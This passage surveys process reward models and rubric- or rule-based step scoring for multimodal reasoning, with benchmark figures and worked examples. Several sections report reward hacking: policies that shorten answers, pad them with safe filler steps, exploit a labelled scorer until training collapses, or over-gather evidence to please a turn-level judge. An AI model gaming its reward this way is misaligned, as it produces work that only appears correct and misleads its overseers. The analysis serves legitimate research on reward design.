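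The ViLBench paper also introduces its own 3B scorer, ViLPRM, trained on 73,560 examples with values between 0 and 1 instead of hard labels. It averaged 31.5% on ViLBench across four models and four sample sizes, compared with 30.6% for URSA's 8B scorer and 30.2% for the untrained 3B model. The differences are small, but ViLPRM used less than a tenth as much training data as URSA's scorer, and its data covered general questions as well as mathematics.

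In one example, URSA's scorer ranked a wrong response above a correct one. The question asked for the perimeter of a parallelogram with sides of 10 and 12 metres, and the correct answer is 44 metres. The wrong response mistook the 12 metres for the height and used trigonometry to reach 47.7 metres. The scorer gave each of the first three steps in this response more than 0.91, but gave the last step of the short, correct response only 0.30. Tu and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematics had taught the scorer to favour complexity.

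### Finding the wrong step

VisualProcessBench, which Wang, Gao and colleagues published with VisualPRM, tests error detection directly. It contains 2,866 solutions by leading VLMs of the time, split into 26,950 steps. Thirteen people took three days to label every step as correct, incorrect or neutral, at a cost of about $1,400. The researchers reviewed about a tenth of the solutions. A scorer has to find all the errors, because a model can make a mistake, correct it and then continue with sound reasoning.

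The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the scorer flags. Suppose 30 of 100 steps are wrong, and a scorer flags 20, of which 12 are wrong. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.4 and F1 for wrong steps is 0.48. F1 for correct steps is 0.83, so the macro F1 is about 65 on a scale of 100, even though the scorer missed 18 of the 30 errors.

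VisualPRM scored 62.0, compared with 60.3 for GPT-4o, 62.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 for random guessing. InternVL2.5-8B scored 48.0, and its F1 was 76.8 for correct steps but only 19.2 for incorrect ones, because it rarely labeled a step incorrect.

By 2026 the scores had risen only slightly. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.5 for its own 7B scorer. Another trained scorer, TIM-PRM, which uses tools to query the image, reached 61.7. Google has since released stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these figures are not an upper limit for judges. Scores also depend on the prompt and setup. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 60.5 in the 2025 study and 57.2 in the 2026 one, a difference as large as some of the reported improvements.

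Reliably locating errors is harder than improving best-of-N selection. A scorer that misses many errors can still improve selection because it only has to score the better response higher more often than not, and mistakes on individual steps partly average out.

### Checking what a step assumes about the image

A low score from an ordinary PRM may mean that the reasoning is invalid, that the model misread the image, or that the PRM did. In one case VisualPRM gave a high score to a step about a "cylindrical hole" that did not exist. The method in *Grounding the Score*, EVPV (explicit visual premise verification), tries to separate the visual premise from the deduction:

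1. The model that answers the question writes down the visual fact each step relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or marks the step as needing none.
2. A separate extractor looks at the image and lists lengths, angles, table entries and relations between objects. It does this once per question, so all the sampled responses share one list.
3. A program compares each stated fact $j$ with the list and gives it a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1.
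4. A step scorer rates each step between −1 and 1. The program shrinks the ratings of image-dependent steps towards 0 if the stated facts have little support.

For a response with $M$ stated facts, the reliability $r$ and the adjusted score of an image-dependent step are

$$r = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(\epsilon+p_j)\Big), \qquad R_t = \sigma\big(\beta(r-\tau)\big)\,R_t^{\text{base}},$$

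where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, $\sigma$ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1, $\tau$ is the reliability threshold and $\beta$ sets how sharply the curve rises. The first formula is a geometric mean, so one unsupported fact weighs heavily. Support scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 give a reliability of 0.34, while their ordinary average is 0.62. With $\tau$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 10, chosen here for illustration, a step rated 0.8 would drop to 0.14. Steps that need no image keep their ratings.

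The extractor was trained on 26,454 lists of facts, which a 235B Qwen model wrote with access to the correct solutions. The 7B step scorer was trained on 19,490 solutions from the VisualPRM dataset, so it learns from continuation labels. EVPV checks premises when the scorer is in use, but does not correct those labels.

The full system scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench. Its score fell to 62.1 without the list of facts, to 63.4 with an ordinary caption in place of the list, and to 59.8 when the team shuffled the facts so that the relations no longer matched. The score also fell steadily as the team flipped a larger share of the facts. These controls show that the content of the list matters, not just the extra text.

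These results do not show that the adjustment in the last step matters. It multiplies each rating by a positive number, so it cannot change a rating's sign. If a step counts as correct whenever its rating is above zero, the adjustment changes no verdict on VisualProcessBench. The same applies to outside judges, which also received the list of facts as evidence. Adding EVPV raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 67.1 to 68.6 and the 235B Qwen model's from 58.5 to 65.5, but the facts in the prompt are a more likely cause than the adjustment.

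The adjustment can matter in best-of-N selection, because the size of each rating affects the ranking. Choosing among eight responses from InternVL2.5-8B, EVPV's scorer averaged 46.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for VisualPRM. For the 38B model, the averages were 58.3% for EVPV and 54.1% for VisualPRM. But the VisualPRM figures are identical to those in its original paper, so the two scorers probably did not choose from the same responses. For the 8B model, EVPV scored 29.5% on the vision-only version of MathVerse, compared with 35.8% for VisualPRM, even though checking visual premises should help most there.

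The check covers only the visual facts that the answering model declares, so a step that relies on the image but declares none keeps its full rating. The reliability score applies to the whole response, so one misread label also lowers the ratings of image-dependent steps that don't use that label.

### A scorer that only checks perception

Perceval, the scorer in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (April 2026), checks each claim a response makes about the image, but not the response's deductions. Given the question, the image and the response, it returns the exact phrases that are false. If it finds none, it reports that the response is correct, even if the arithmetic is wrong.

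Perceval's labels come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked responses claim by claim, rather than from continuations. Qwen2.5-VL models produced the responses by answering questions mostly from visual search data, which ask about small objects in large photographs. Because Gemini checked each claim, a misreading that leads to the right answer can still get a negative label if Gemini detects it. But Perceval learned to imitate these checks, so it also learned Gemini's own misreadings.

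During reinforcement learning, a program finds the flagged phrases in the response and changes the advantage of their tokens:

$$A'_{t} = A - \alpha\, m_t\, |A|,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 otherwise. The best setting was $\alpha$ = 0.1. In the example of counting blue cups, the words about a nonexistent red cup would have an advantage of +1.10 instead of +1.22 in a correct response, and −0.90 instead of −0.82 in a wrong one. The update still reinforces the false words when the answer is right, only slightly less than before. Even the largest allowed value, $\alpha$ = 1, would only reduce their advantage to zero.

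Too strong a penalty lowered accuracy. On V\*, a visual search test, the 3B model scored 80.1% with ordinary GRPO, 83.3% with $\alpha$ = 0.1 and 78.5% with $\alpha$ = 0.3. The team attributes the drop to Perceval flagging whole phrases, which means a strong penalty also falls on harmless words such as articles and prepositions.

The gains were modest and fairly broad. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 58.2% with GRPO to 59.8% for the 3B model, and from 62.6% to 63.7% for the 7B model. V\* has only 191 questions, so the 3B model's gain there is six more right answers. The team used Perceval only on training questions about perception and ordinary GRPO on the mathematics questions, yet accuracy on the MathVision benchmark rose by about three points for both models. A plausible reason is that the models read diagrams better, though the study did not test this separately.

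Perceval can also repair a response after training. A program cuts the response off just before the first false phrase and lets the model continue, then repeats this until Perceval finds no more errors or a limit is reached. With up to 16 rounds, the 3B model scored 89.5% on V\*, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote over 16 responses. On BLINK the difference was only one point. Adding a sentence that explained the error before the model continued worked slightly less well than just cutting the text.

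The team also looked for reward hacking. The share of responses that Perceval flagged fell early in training and then levelled off. They argue that a model learning to deceive the scorer would have kept pushing this share down. But because Perceval did the flagging, the fall could mean that the model made fewer false claims or that it made more false claims that Perceval missed. Having people or a different model check the same responses would help show which happened.

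## Scoring steps with rules, rubrics and repeated continuations

A trained step scorer needs a large set of labelled solutions, and it may score badly when traces differ from its training data. Several methods score traces during reinforcement learning without training such a scorer. Some use fixed rules to compare intermediate results with a reference solution, some have the model finish the problem several times from each step, and some have a general-purpose model grade the trace against a rubric (a list of criteria).

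Most of these methods combine their scores into one reward for the whole response, so GRPO still reinforces a false step if that reward is high.

### Matching key results

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-VL*, start from existing worked solutions and have GPT-4 extract the variables and equations that lead to the answer. They shorten each of these key steps to a few words and store it in several equivalent forms, such as "6/3 = 2" and "6 divided by 3 equals 2". During training, a program checks which key steps appear in a response. If $k$ is the share it finds, the reward is

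$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.1k & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ 0.1k & \text{if the answer is wrong,}\\ 0 & \text{if there is no answer.}\end{cases}$$

The weight of 0.1 matters most when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose a group has four wrong responses, which contain three, two, two and one of the four key steps. Their rewards are 0.075, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.025, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With an answer reward alone, the group would provide no learning signal. Zhang and colleagues wanted to fix this because small models solve few hard questions.

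They also give a reward of 1, the same as for a right answer, to any response that describes the image and gives a rationale before the numbered steps, and puts the answer last. This reward checks only that the parts are present and in the right order, though they present it as a check on logic.

In the main results, the 7B model averaged 57.1% over eight benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for ordinary GRPO, but the GRPO model had skipped the imitation stage. When training started from the same imitation-trained model in both cases, MathVista accuracy was 63.5% with the new rewards and 62.3% with an answer reward. Key-step matching without the layout reward gave 62.4%, so there is little evidence that the matching itself helped.

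Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, compare every step the model writes with a reference solution. They take one solution per problem from the VisualPRM dataset and keep only the steps labelled correct. The model has to put a result in a box at the end of each step. A program compares numbers within a tolerance, converts formulas to a standard form, and ignores differences in capitals and spacing in short texts. It goes through the steps in order and uses each reference result only once. For a response with $M$ steps, where $z_i$ is 1 if step $i$ matches and 0 otherwise, the reward is

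$$R_{\text{rule}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i,$$

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{ans}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{ans}}\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}}),$$

where $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if the last boxed result equals the final answer. A well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.10 however many steps match, and a right one earns between 0.35 and 1.21. Matching steps therefore cannot make up for a wrong answer, but a group of wrong answers again provides no signal.

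The formula divides by the number of steps written, so padding a response lowers its score and leaving steps out can raise it. A response whose only step contains the right answer gets the full $R_{\text{rule}}$ of 1 if that result is also in the reference, while a careful four-step solution with one unmatched result gets 0.75.

Li and colleagues state that matching "does not establish the semantic validity of an arbitrary derivation". The program compares only the boxed results, not the explanation around them. In the umbrella example, the trace that reads both bars correctly and then applies a false rule about half the smaller bar would earn full marks, because its results are 60, 40 and 20. The reference can also contain false steps, because its labels come from continuations.

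Training with StructReward raised the average accuracy of the original Qwen3-VL models over four benchmarks from 50.8% to 54.4% at 2B, from 60.3% to 64.4% at 4B, and from 66.2% to 70.6% at 8B. The training also included imitation and exercises in judging responses and finding errors. Removing one type of exercise at a time lowered the 4B average to 63.0% or 63.5%. No experiment isolates the effect of the step reward, and Li and colleagues do not report a run with an answer reward alone.

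### Continuing from each step

The method of Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, needs only the right answer to each question, not a reference solution. It takes the Monte Carlo estimates that others use to label data for step scorers and uses them directly as rewards. The model in training writes $M$ continuations from each step. If a share $c_i$ of those from step $i$ succeed, the process reward over the first $K$ steps is

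$$R_{\text{proc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i,$$

with $M$ = 4 and $K$ at most 6.

Suppose a trace has three steps, and four continuations are sampled from each. Three succeed from the first step, three from the second and one from the third, so the process reward is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. The drop at the third step suggests a mistake there, but it could easily be chance, because with four continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of one step's score is 25 percentage points.

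Sampling the continuations takes a lot of compute, which Wu and colleagues call their main limitation. They sample four responses per question and score up to six steps in each, with four continuations per step, so a question can require 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 extra continuations. Continuations from later steps are shorter because they start closer to the answer.

The table shows average accuracy on four video benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-8B.

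| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Imitation only | 53.8% |
| Imitation, then answer reward | 57.6% |
| Imitation, then both rewards | 57.9% |
| Imitation, then process reward | 59.7% |

The process reward beat the answer reward by 2.2 points, with the largest gain on VideoMathQA, from 27.9% to 31.7%. But the answer-reward run used 4 samples per question, compared with up to 100 for the process reward. A fairer test would give both runs equal computation, for example by using larger groups of samples with the answer reward, since larger groups raised accuracy in *MIRL*.

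The 96 continuations may also produce no learning signal on hard questions, where the model rarely succeeds from any step. If a trace's average score is below 0.5, the formula replaces that score with a penalty that exactly cancels a bonus for writing more steps. When training uses the process reward alone, all well-formatted traces below the threshold therefore earn essentially the same reward.

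As with continuation labels, a false step gets full marks if it leads to correct answers. When training uses only the process reward, the response's own answer does not affect the reward, so a response can reason towards the correct answer, give a different one and still score highly.

### Checklists from the model's own solutions

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two traces that would earn the same answer reward. The problem is to find how many small rhombuses make up a telescopic door 8 units wide, if each rhombus has sides of 0.4 units and an angle of 60°. The first trace calculates 20, halves it to 10, adds 1 to get 11, and then answers 20. The second divides 8 by 0.4 and answers 20. The paper presents the second trace as fully consistent, although that trace calls the rhombus an equilateral triangle.

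Their method builds a checklist for each problem from the model's own solutions. They first train Qwen2.5-VL-7B briefly with an ordinary answer reward, then have it answer each training question eight times. If more than three answers are right, a text model with 120 billion parameters compares those traces and lists the steps they share. The lists average 3.5 criteria of about 23 words each. During training, a smaller text model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

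$$r = \lambda\,r_{\text{ans}} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}}.$$

The judge can recognise a step written in different words or symbols, while R1-VL's program finds only the forms on its list. In one case, the judge matched the trace to the checklist even though the checklist used $a$ and $b$ for two lengths and the trace used $x$.

The table shows average results over five benchmarks. A second judge decided whether each right answer followed from its trace.

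| Reward | Right answers | Right answers that follow from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Answers and a judge without checklists | 53.1% | 49.4% |
| Answers and a judge with checklists | 55.3% | 53.2% |

The checklists improved consistency more than accuracy. The share of responses with a right answer that did not follow from the trace fell from 6.7% to 2.0%. A judge without a checklist improved consistency less and did not raise accuracy, so the specific criteria seem to matter. When Jia and colleagues trained on Geometry3K instead, average accuracy was 51.0% with checklists and 49.7% without. The judge made each training step about 40% slower.

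A step can be false even if it is common among solutions that reach the right answer. The model that writes the checklist receives the question, the answer and the traces, but not the image. It can check the arithmetic from the text, as instructed, but it cannot check a length or angle against the diagram. If most of the traces with right answers share a misreading, the checklist may include it, and a trace with the correct reading will lose credit. Two graduate students gave 100 checklists an average of 4.18 out of 5 for relevance and correctness, so most seem reasonable.

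The method also produced no checklist for a third of the questions. These are probably the hardest ones for the model, since the method needs at least four right answers out of eight to produce a checklist.

### Validity, completeness and coherence

*Genesis* (2026) combines a judge with a written reference trace for each question. Its training images are edited versions of existing ones, such as a scene with an object added or removed. Gemini writes a trace for each image that describes the scene, identifies the relevant objects, reasons about them and gives the answer. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B serves as the judge, and the response gets three scores between 0 and 1:

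- **Validity** is whether each step follows from the earlier ones.
- **Completeness** is how much of the reference trace the response covers. A program pairs the steps in order and averages their similarity in meaning, counting a missing reference step as 0.
- **Coherence** is whether neighbouring steps fit together without contradictions or circular reasoning.

The reward is

$$R = \alpha_{\text{ans}}R_{\text{ans}} + \alpha_{\text{rub}}(\beta_1 u_{\text{valid}} + \beta_2 u_{\text{complete}} + \beta_3 u_{\text{coherent}}) + \alpha_{\text{format}}R_{\text{format}},$$

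with the largest weight on the answer and the smallest on format.

The paper defines a step as valid if it follows from both the earlier steps and the visual evidence, but Qwen3-32B is a text model and cannot see the image. Only the completeness score, through the reference trace, connects the grades to the image. The reference trace is not fully reliable either, because Gemini receives the right answer and is told to reason towards it, so it can write a plausible justification that misdescribes the image.

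The comparison with an answer reward used a 32B model and the same training data. With the rubric, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 68.5% on LogicVista, from 45.2% to 46.5% on EMMA, and from 28.4% to 29.9% on the sub-questions of ZeroBench. On the other four benchmarks, the difference was about 0.2 points or less. The gains over the original model are much larger, but most of them do not come from the rubric. On MMMU-Pro, for example, accuracy rose from the original model's 47.9% to 66.5%, but training with an answer reward alone reached 66.4%.

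### Judging the images a model draws

Some models can draw images as part of their reasoning. For example, a model might redraw a photograph with a red box around a licence plate, then use the new image to read the number. In *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) train BAGEL, a 7B model, to do this with a method called BRAID. GPT-5.2 receives the question, the original image and the drawn one, and gives the drawing four scores from 1 to 10. The scores measure whether the model chose and carried out the right visual operation, whether the drawing is faithful to the original, whether it provides useful evidence, and how unlikely it is to mislead.

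BRAID compares each score with the scores of the other drawings for the same question and adds the results to the advantage from the final answer:

$$A_{\text{image}} = A_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\sum_{c=1}^{4}\frac{r_c - \text{mean}(r_c)}{\text{std}(r_c)}.$$

The text keeps the ordinary advantage $A_{\text{ans}}$, so unlike the other methods in this section, BRAID applies the judge's score only to the part of the response that the judge examined.

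Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 62.0% after imitation, 62.7% after reinforcement learning without the judge's scores, and 65.2% with them. The gain from the judge was largest on V\*, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 68.4%. The method can require 24 judgements per question, since each question has eight responses with up to three drawings in each.

A model can draw well on an image and still misread it. In one response, the model drew a box around a police van's plate, then misquoted the correct option, "OU68 EPD", as "OU688EPO". It still chose that option, so the answer reward would reinforce the mistake. The image judge would not penalize it either, because it does not score the text.

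### One misread angle

Suppose a diagram shows triangle ABC with an angle of 40° at A and 75° at B, and the question asks which side is longest. The angle at C is 65°, so B is the largest angle and the side opposite it, AC, is the longest. A model misreads the first angle and writes:

1. Angle A is 50°.
2. Angle B is 75°.
3. Angle C is 180° − 50° − 75° = 55°.
4. B is the largest angle, so AC is the longest side.

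The answer is right and every deduction is valid, but the first step is false. The table compares this trace with an accurate one. It assumes that the references and the checklist contain the four true results (40°, 75°, 65° and AC), and it leaves out R1-VL's layout reward.

| Score | Accurate trace | Misread trace | Does the score fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 1 | No |
| R1-VL | 1.10 | 1.05 | Yes, because 50° and 55° match nothing |
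| StructReward | 1.21 | 0.78 | Yes, for the same reason |
| ProcessThinker | About 1 | About 1 | No, because continuations still reach AC |
| AutoRubric's checklist | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Yes |
| Genesis, validity and coherence | High | High | No, because the steps fit together |
| Genesis, completeness | High | Somewhat lower | Probably, but perhaps only slightly |
| BRAID's image judge | Depends on the drawing | Depends on the drawing | Only if the error appears in a drawing |

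The completeness score may barely fall because "angle A is 50°" and "angle A is 40°" are similar sentences. R1-VL's difference of 0.05 is also small, but GRPO magnifies it. If half the responses in a group score like the accurate trace and half like the misread one, their advantages are +1 and −1.

The checklist's result depends on the traces used to build it. If the traces with the right final answer gave different values for angle A, the checklist might include only the rule about the largest angle, and the trace with the misreading would pass. If most of them gave 50°, the accurate trace would lose credit.

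If the question were about angle C instead, the misread trace would end in 55°, and the answer reward alone would be enough to penalize it. Continuations could then help locate the error, since few of those started after the first step would reach the correct answer unless the model checked the diagram again.

### Other valid solutions

The rules detect the misread angle by comparing it with a reference, so they can also penalize a correct solution that uses a different method. Suppose a model reads both angles correctly, calculates the exterior angle at C as 115°, and subtracts it from 180° to get 65°. R1-VL would still give full credit because all four key results are present. StructReward would match only four of the five steps and lower the reward from 1.21 to 1.04.

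The penalty grows when a correct solution has less in common with the reference. Suppose half of a group's responses match the reference throughout, a quarter reach the right answer in four steps but match the reference only in the last result, and a quarter are wrong but well formatted. StructReward gives them 1.21, 0.57 and 0.10, so their advantages are +0.94, −0.44 and −1.43. The update then makes the second kind of response less likely, even though its method is valid and its answer is right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions may receive incomplete credit. Matching each response against several references would reduce the problem.

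A checklist keeps only the steps that the model's correct solutions share, so it is more tolerant when those solutions use different methods. If the model nearly always uses the same method, the checklist will contain that method's steps. ProcessThinker accepts any method that leads to the right answer, so it also accepts the misread angle.

In the *Genesis* experiments, adding an imitation stage before reinforcement learning lowered results on math-heavy benchmarks. The paper suggests that copying the reference traces too closely kept the model from finding other valid derivations. Its completeness score also rewards similarity to those traces, so it may have a similar but milder effect.

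### Judges that misread the image

A judge that sees the diagram could check the trace against it directly, without a reference. But it has to read the angle correctly and then use that reading when it scores the trace. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes failures at both steps. Some judges misread the image. Others answer correctly when asked directly about the image, but still accept a plausible response that contradicts it. In the paper's tests, judges reliably rejected responses when both the visual claims and the reasoning were wrong, but their accuracy dropped substantially when only the visual claims were wrong, as in the trace with the misread angle.

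A larger judge may not be enough, because *Lost in Perception* (2026) found that models of all sizes often misdescribed geometry diagrams. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites evidence that most errors by multimodal judges come from perception. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, a test of such judges, the strongest model was 75% to 80% accurate, compared with over 90% for humans.

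A judge can still be useful when it is worse at the task than the model it trains. In Hu and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 scores 43.3% on SAT, a test of spatial reasoning, while the BRAID model reaches 58.7%. Adding the scores GPT-5.2 gave as a judge to the training still raised accuracy on SAT by 2.7 points. Checking whether a drawing matches the original may be easier than answering the question. For the triangle, however, the judge has to read the angle itself, and if it also misreads it as 50°, it will mark down the accurate trace.

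## What happens when step scores become the training target

Using a scorer to reward the model during training changes what the model writes, whereas using it to pick the best of several finished responses does not. Over many updates, training amounts to a search for responses that the scorer overrates.

Suppose a scorer overrates traces that restate the question several times, and the model writes one such trace in every 1,000. In best-of-8 selection, fewer than 1% of questions will have such a trace among their eight samples, so the flaw will barely affect the scorer's benchmark results. A training step with 512 questions and eight rollouts each contains about four such traces, and each gets a positive advantage if it scores above its group's average. If every update then raises the odds of such a trace by 10%, these traces will make up half of the model's output after about 73 updates.

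### Two scorers that rank equally well

A text-only experiment shows that a step scorer's ranking ability is a poor guide to this risk. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two step scorers from the same 14B language model on the same mathematics solutions. One learned from human labels of the first wrong step, while the other used no step or answer labels.

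To train the unlabelled scorer, they put a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probabilities that the language model gives to these signs. The score for the claim that step $j$ contains the first mistake is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

If the model gives the plus sign, which marks a correct step, probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 in a three-step solution, the probability that the first mistake is in step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the probability of no mistake is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.22. The model scored several solutions in one prompt, so that earlier ones served as examples for later ones, and the scorer was trained to pick positions with high joint scores. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the scorer's F1 score was 8.5 to 13.3 points higher than when the same language model judged each solution alone.

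The two scorers selected solutions equally well. When they chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.0% with the labelled scorer and 60.1% with the unlabelled one. Eight scorers from other teams ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%.

When the labelled scorer supplied the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 iterations and the 1.5B version after several hundred. With the unlabelled scorer, both models finished training without signs of reward hacking. A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to exploit both scorers. Adding an answer reward on 10% of the training data did not reliably fix the runs with the labelled scorer. The training method already made hacking harder because it credits a solution with roughly its lowest step score, so a model cannot gain by adding easy steps.

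The 1.5B model averaged 47.3% with the unlabelled scorer and 43.2% with an ordinary answer reward. That gain is less informative than the collapses, since even random rewards have raised the scores of a Qwen2.5-Math model. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why their scorer was more robust, so it is too early to conclude that scorers are safer without labels. But best-of-8 accuracy alone would have given no reason to prefer either scorer.

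### Adding step scores to GRPO

The URSA project ran a similar test with images. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*, the team added the output of its own step scorer to GRPO in two ways while training its 8B model. The first way adds a rollout's average step score $\bar s_i$ to its answer reward:

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{ans}} + \bar s_i.$$

The second gives each step $t$ its own advantage, using the step's score $s_{i,t}$:

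$$A_{i,t} = s_{i,t}\,\frac{\bar s_i - \text{mean}(\bar s)}{\text{std}(\bar s)} + A_i^{\text{ans}}.$$

On 500 test questions from the team's own dataset, both versions ended up less accurate than GRPO with an answer reward alone. Both also wrote shorter responses with fewer steps.

The team traces the shortening to the scorer's training labels. In a solution with a wrong answer, the steps after the first error rarely lead back to the right answer, so the scorer learned to give late steps lower scores in general. If it gives the first step of a sound solution 0.95 and each later step 0.05 less than the one before, a three-step solution averages 0.90 and an eight-step solution 0.775, so the model can raise its average score by stopping early.

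The model also learned to write safe statements that contribute little to the solution. In one question, the adjacent angles AOB, BOC and COD are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4. The bisectors of AOB and COD form an angle of 84°, and the task is to find AOB. The model restates the ratio, notes the bisectors and writes that it will set up an equation, none of which is wrong. It then multiplies 84° by 2/9 and answers 18.66°. But the 84° spans half of AOB, all of BOC and half of COD, which makes 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 parts of 14° each. AOB is two parts, so the correct answer is 28°.

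Under the first method, a wrong answer can never outscore a right one, because a right answer starts with 1 point and the average step score cannot exceed 1. The method probably did its harm through comparisons among right answers or among wrong ones. If all eight rollouts are right, four with three steps and four with eight, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. GRPO gives the same advantages to right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. The team had removed questions that the model always or never solved, but only once, before training, so such groups would return as the model improved.

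As printed, the second method's formula can give the largest penalty to the steps with the highest scores. If a rollout's average step score is one standard deviation below the group's, the fraction in the formula is −1. A step that scored 0.9 then gets −0.9 from the process term, while a step that scored 0.2 gets only −0.2. The second method's failure is therefore weaker evidence against step scores in general than the first method's.

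### Penalizing sharp drops

The URSA team next asked which part of the scorer's output it could still trust. During GRPO training, the scorer stayed about as good at choosing among sampled responses, and a sharp fall in its score from one step to the next remained a useful sign of a wrong answer. The team's remedy, PS-GRPO (process-supervised GRPO), uses only these falls. It computes the largest relative drop between neighbouring steps,

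$$\delta = \max_j \frac{s_j - s_{j+1}}{s_j},$$

and sets the reward to

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right and } \delta < \rho,\\ 1-\gamma & \text{if the answer is right and } \delta \ge \rho,\\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

with $\rho$ = 0.3 and $\gamma$ = 0.5.

The paper shows the step scores for two solutions to a problem about tangents to a circle. In the correct solution, the largest drop is 10%, from 0.98 to 0.88. In the other, the score falls 49%, from 0.90 to 0.46, when the solution misapplies a theorem about inscribed angles. Because of that drop, the solution would have received a reward of 0.5 if its answer had been right. Its answer was wrong, so its reward would be zero.

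Suppose five rollouts for one question include two right answers without a drop, one right answer with a drop, and two wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.12, +1.12, 0, −1.12 and −1.12. The update no longer reinforces the right answer with a drop, but does not discourage it either. This could stop GRPO from reinforcing responses like one in which the model wrote "Let me guess" before choosing the right perimeter for a triangle.

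The design prevents the most direct way of exploiting the scorer, because plausible steps earn nothing when the answer is wrong. It also reduces the pressure to be brief, since a slow decline in the scores triggers no penalty, but some pressure probably remains. If the scorer raises a false alarm at 3% of the transitions between steps, it will penalize 9% of sound four-step solutions and 28% of sound twelve-step ones. When all five answers are right, a false alarm on just one solution gives it an advantage of −2.

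The team compared PS-GRPO with ordinary GRPO on the same set of about 15,000 questions, with the same settings. Average accuracy over six benchmarks improved by 6.8% with PS-GRPO and 3.1% with GRPO, in relative terms. PS-GRPO raised the average from 54.7% to 58.2%, while GRPO's gain works out to about 1.7 percentage points.

The size of the penalty matters. With $\gamma$ = 1, a right answer with a drop gets as little reward as a wrong one, and the average was 56.3%, roughly the level of ordinary GRPO. Smaller penalties of 0.3 and 0.7 gave 57.9% and 57.5%. Moving the threshold for a drop to 0.2 or 0.4 gave 57.0% and 57.3%. The headline figure comes from the best of the six settings, measured on the same benchmarks, so it may slightly overstate the method's performance.

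PS-GRPO also raised the average scores of two other models by 3.0 and 2.5 points after an imitation stage, but there was no ordinary GRPO run for comparison. All these results count only right answers, so they don't show how often the trained model still reaches one through a misreading, the fault the penalty is meant to reduce.

### An editing agent that keeps looking

URSA's scorer pushed the model to write less. A judge with different preferences had the opposite effect in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, October 2026), where the model edits film trailers over dozens of turns. Zhao, Cao and Hu built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. In three of the four task types, the model selects shots, orders them, or chooses where each shot begins and ends. In the fourth, Fine Cut, it adds sound and transitions and renders the result.

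They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates. A program, a judge or both scored the finished edit. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn three times, and the algorithm averaged the votes. The advantage of turn $t$ in rollout $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}},$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ comes from the finished edit and $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ compares the turn's score with the scores for the same turn number in other rollouts. One run kept $\lambda$ at 0.5. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20, lowered it to zero by update 30, and trained on finished edits alone after that.

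With the fixed weight, the process reward rose throughout training, but the score for the finished edit fell after update 30. The final models behaved as follows on 81 tasks from films outside the training set.

| Training | Score, all tasks | Score, Fine Cut | Tool calls per task | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Finished edit only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
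| With turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| With turn scores, weight lowered to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

The judge gave higher scores to turns in which the model looked at frames, reasoned and checked its work. These are good habits and probably helped early in training. Later in training, the model kept collecting evidence until it used up its allowance, often without delivering an edit. The process term does not discourage this, because it compares each turn only with the same turn in other rollouts and does not measure whether another turn was needed.

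Lowering the weight to zero brought the average score on the three shorter task types back level with training on finished edits alone (0.568 compared with 0.559). On Fine Cut, the score was 46% higher, based on the rounded figures in the table. Zhao and colleagues suggest that turn scores help more on Fine Cut because its rollouts more often contain both good and bad turns. An ordinary outcome reward gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage.

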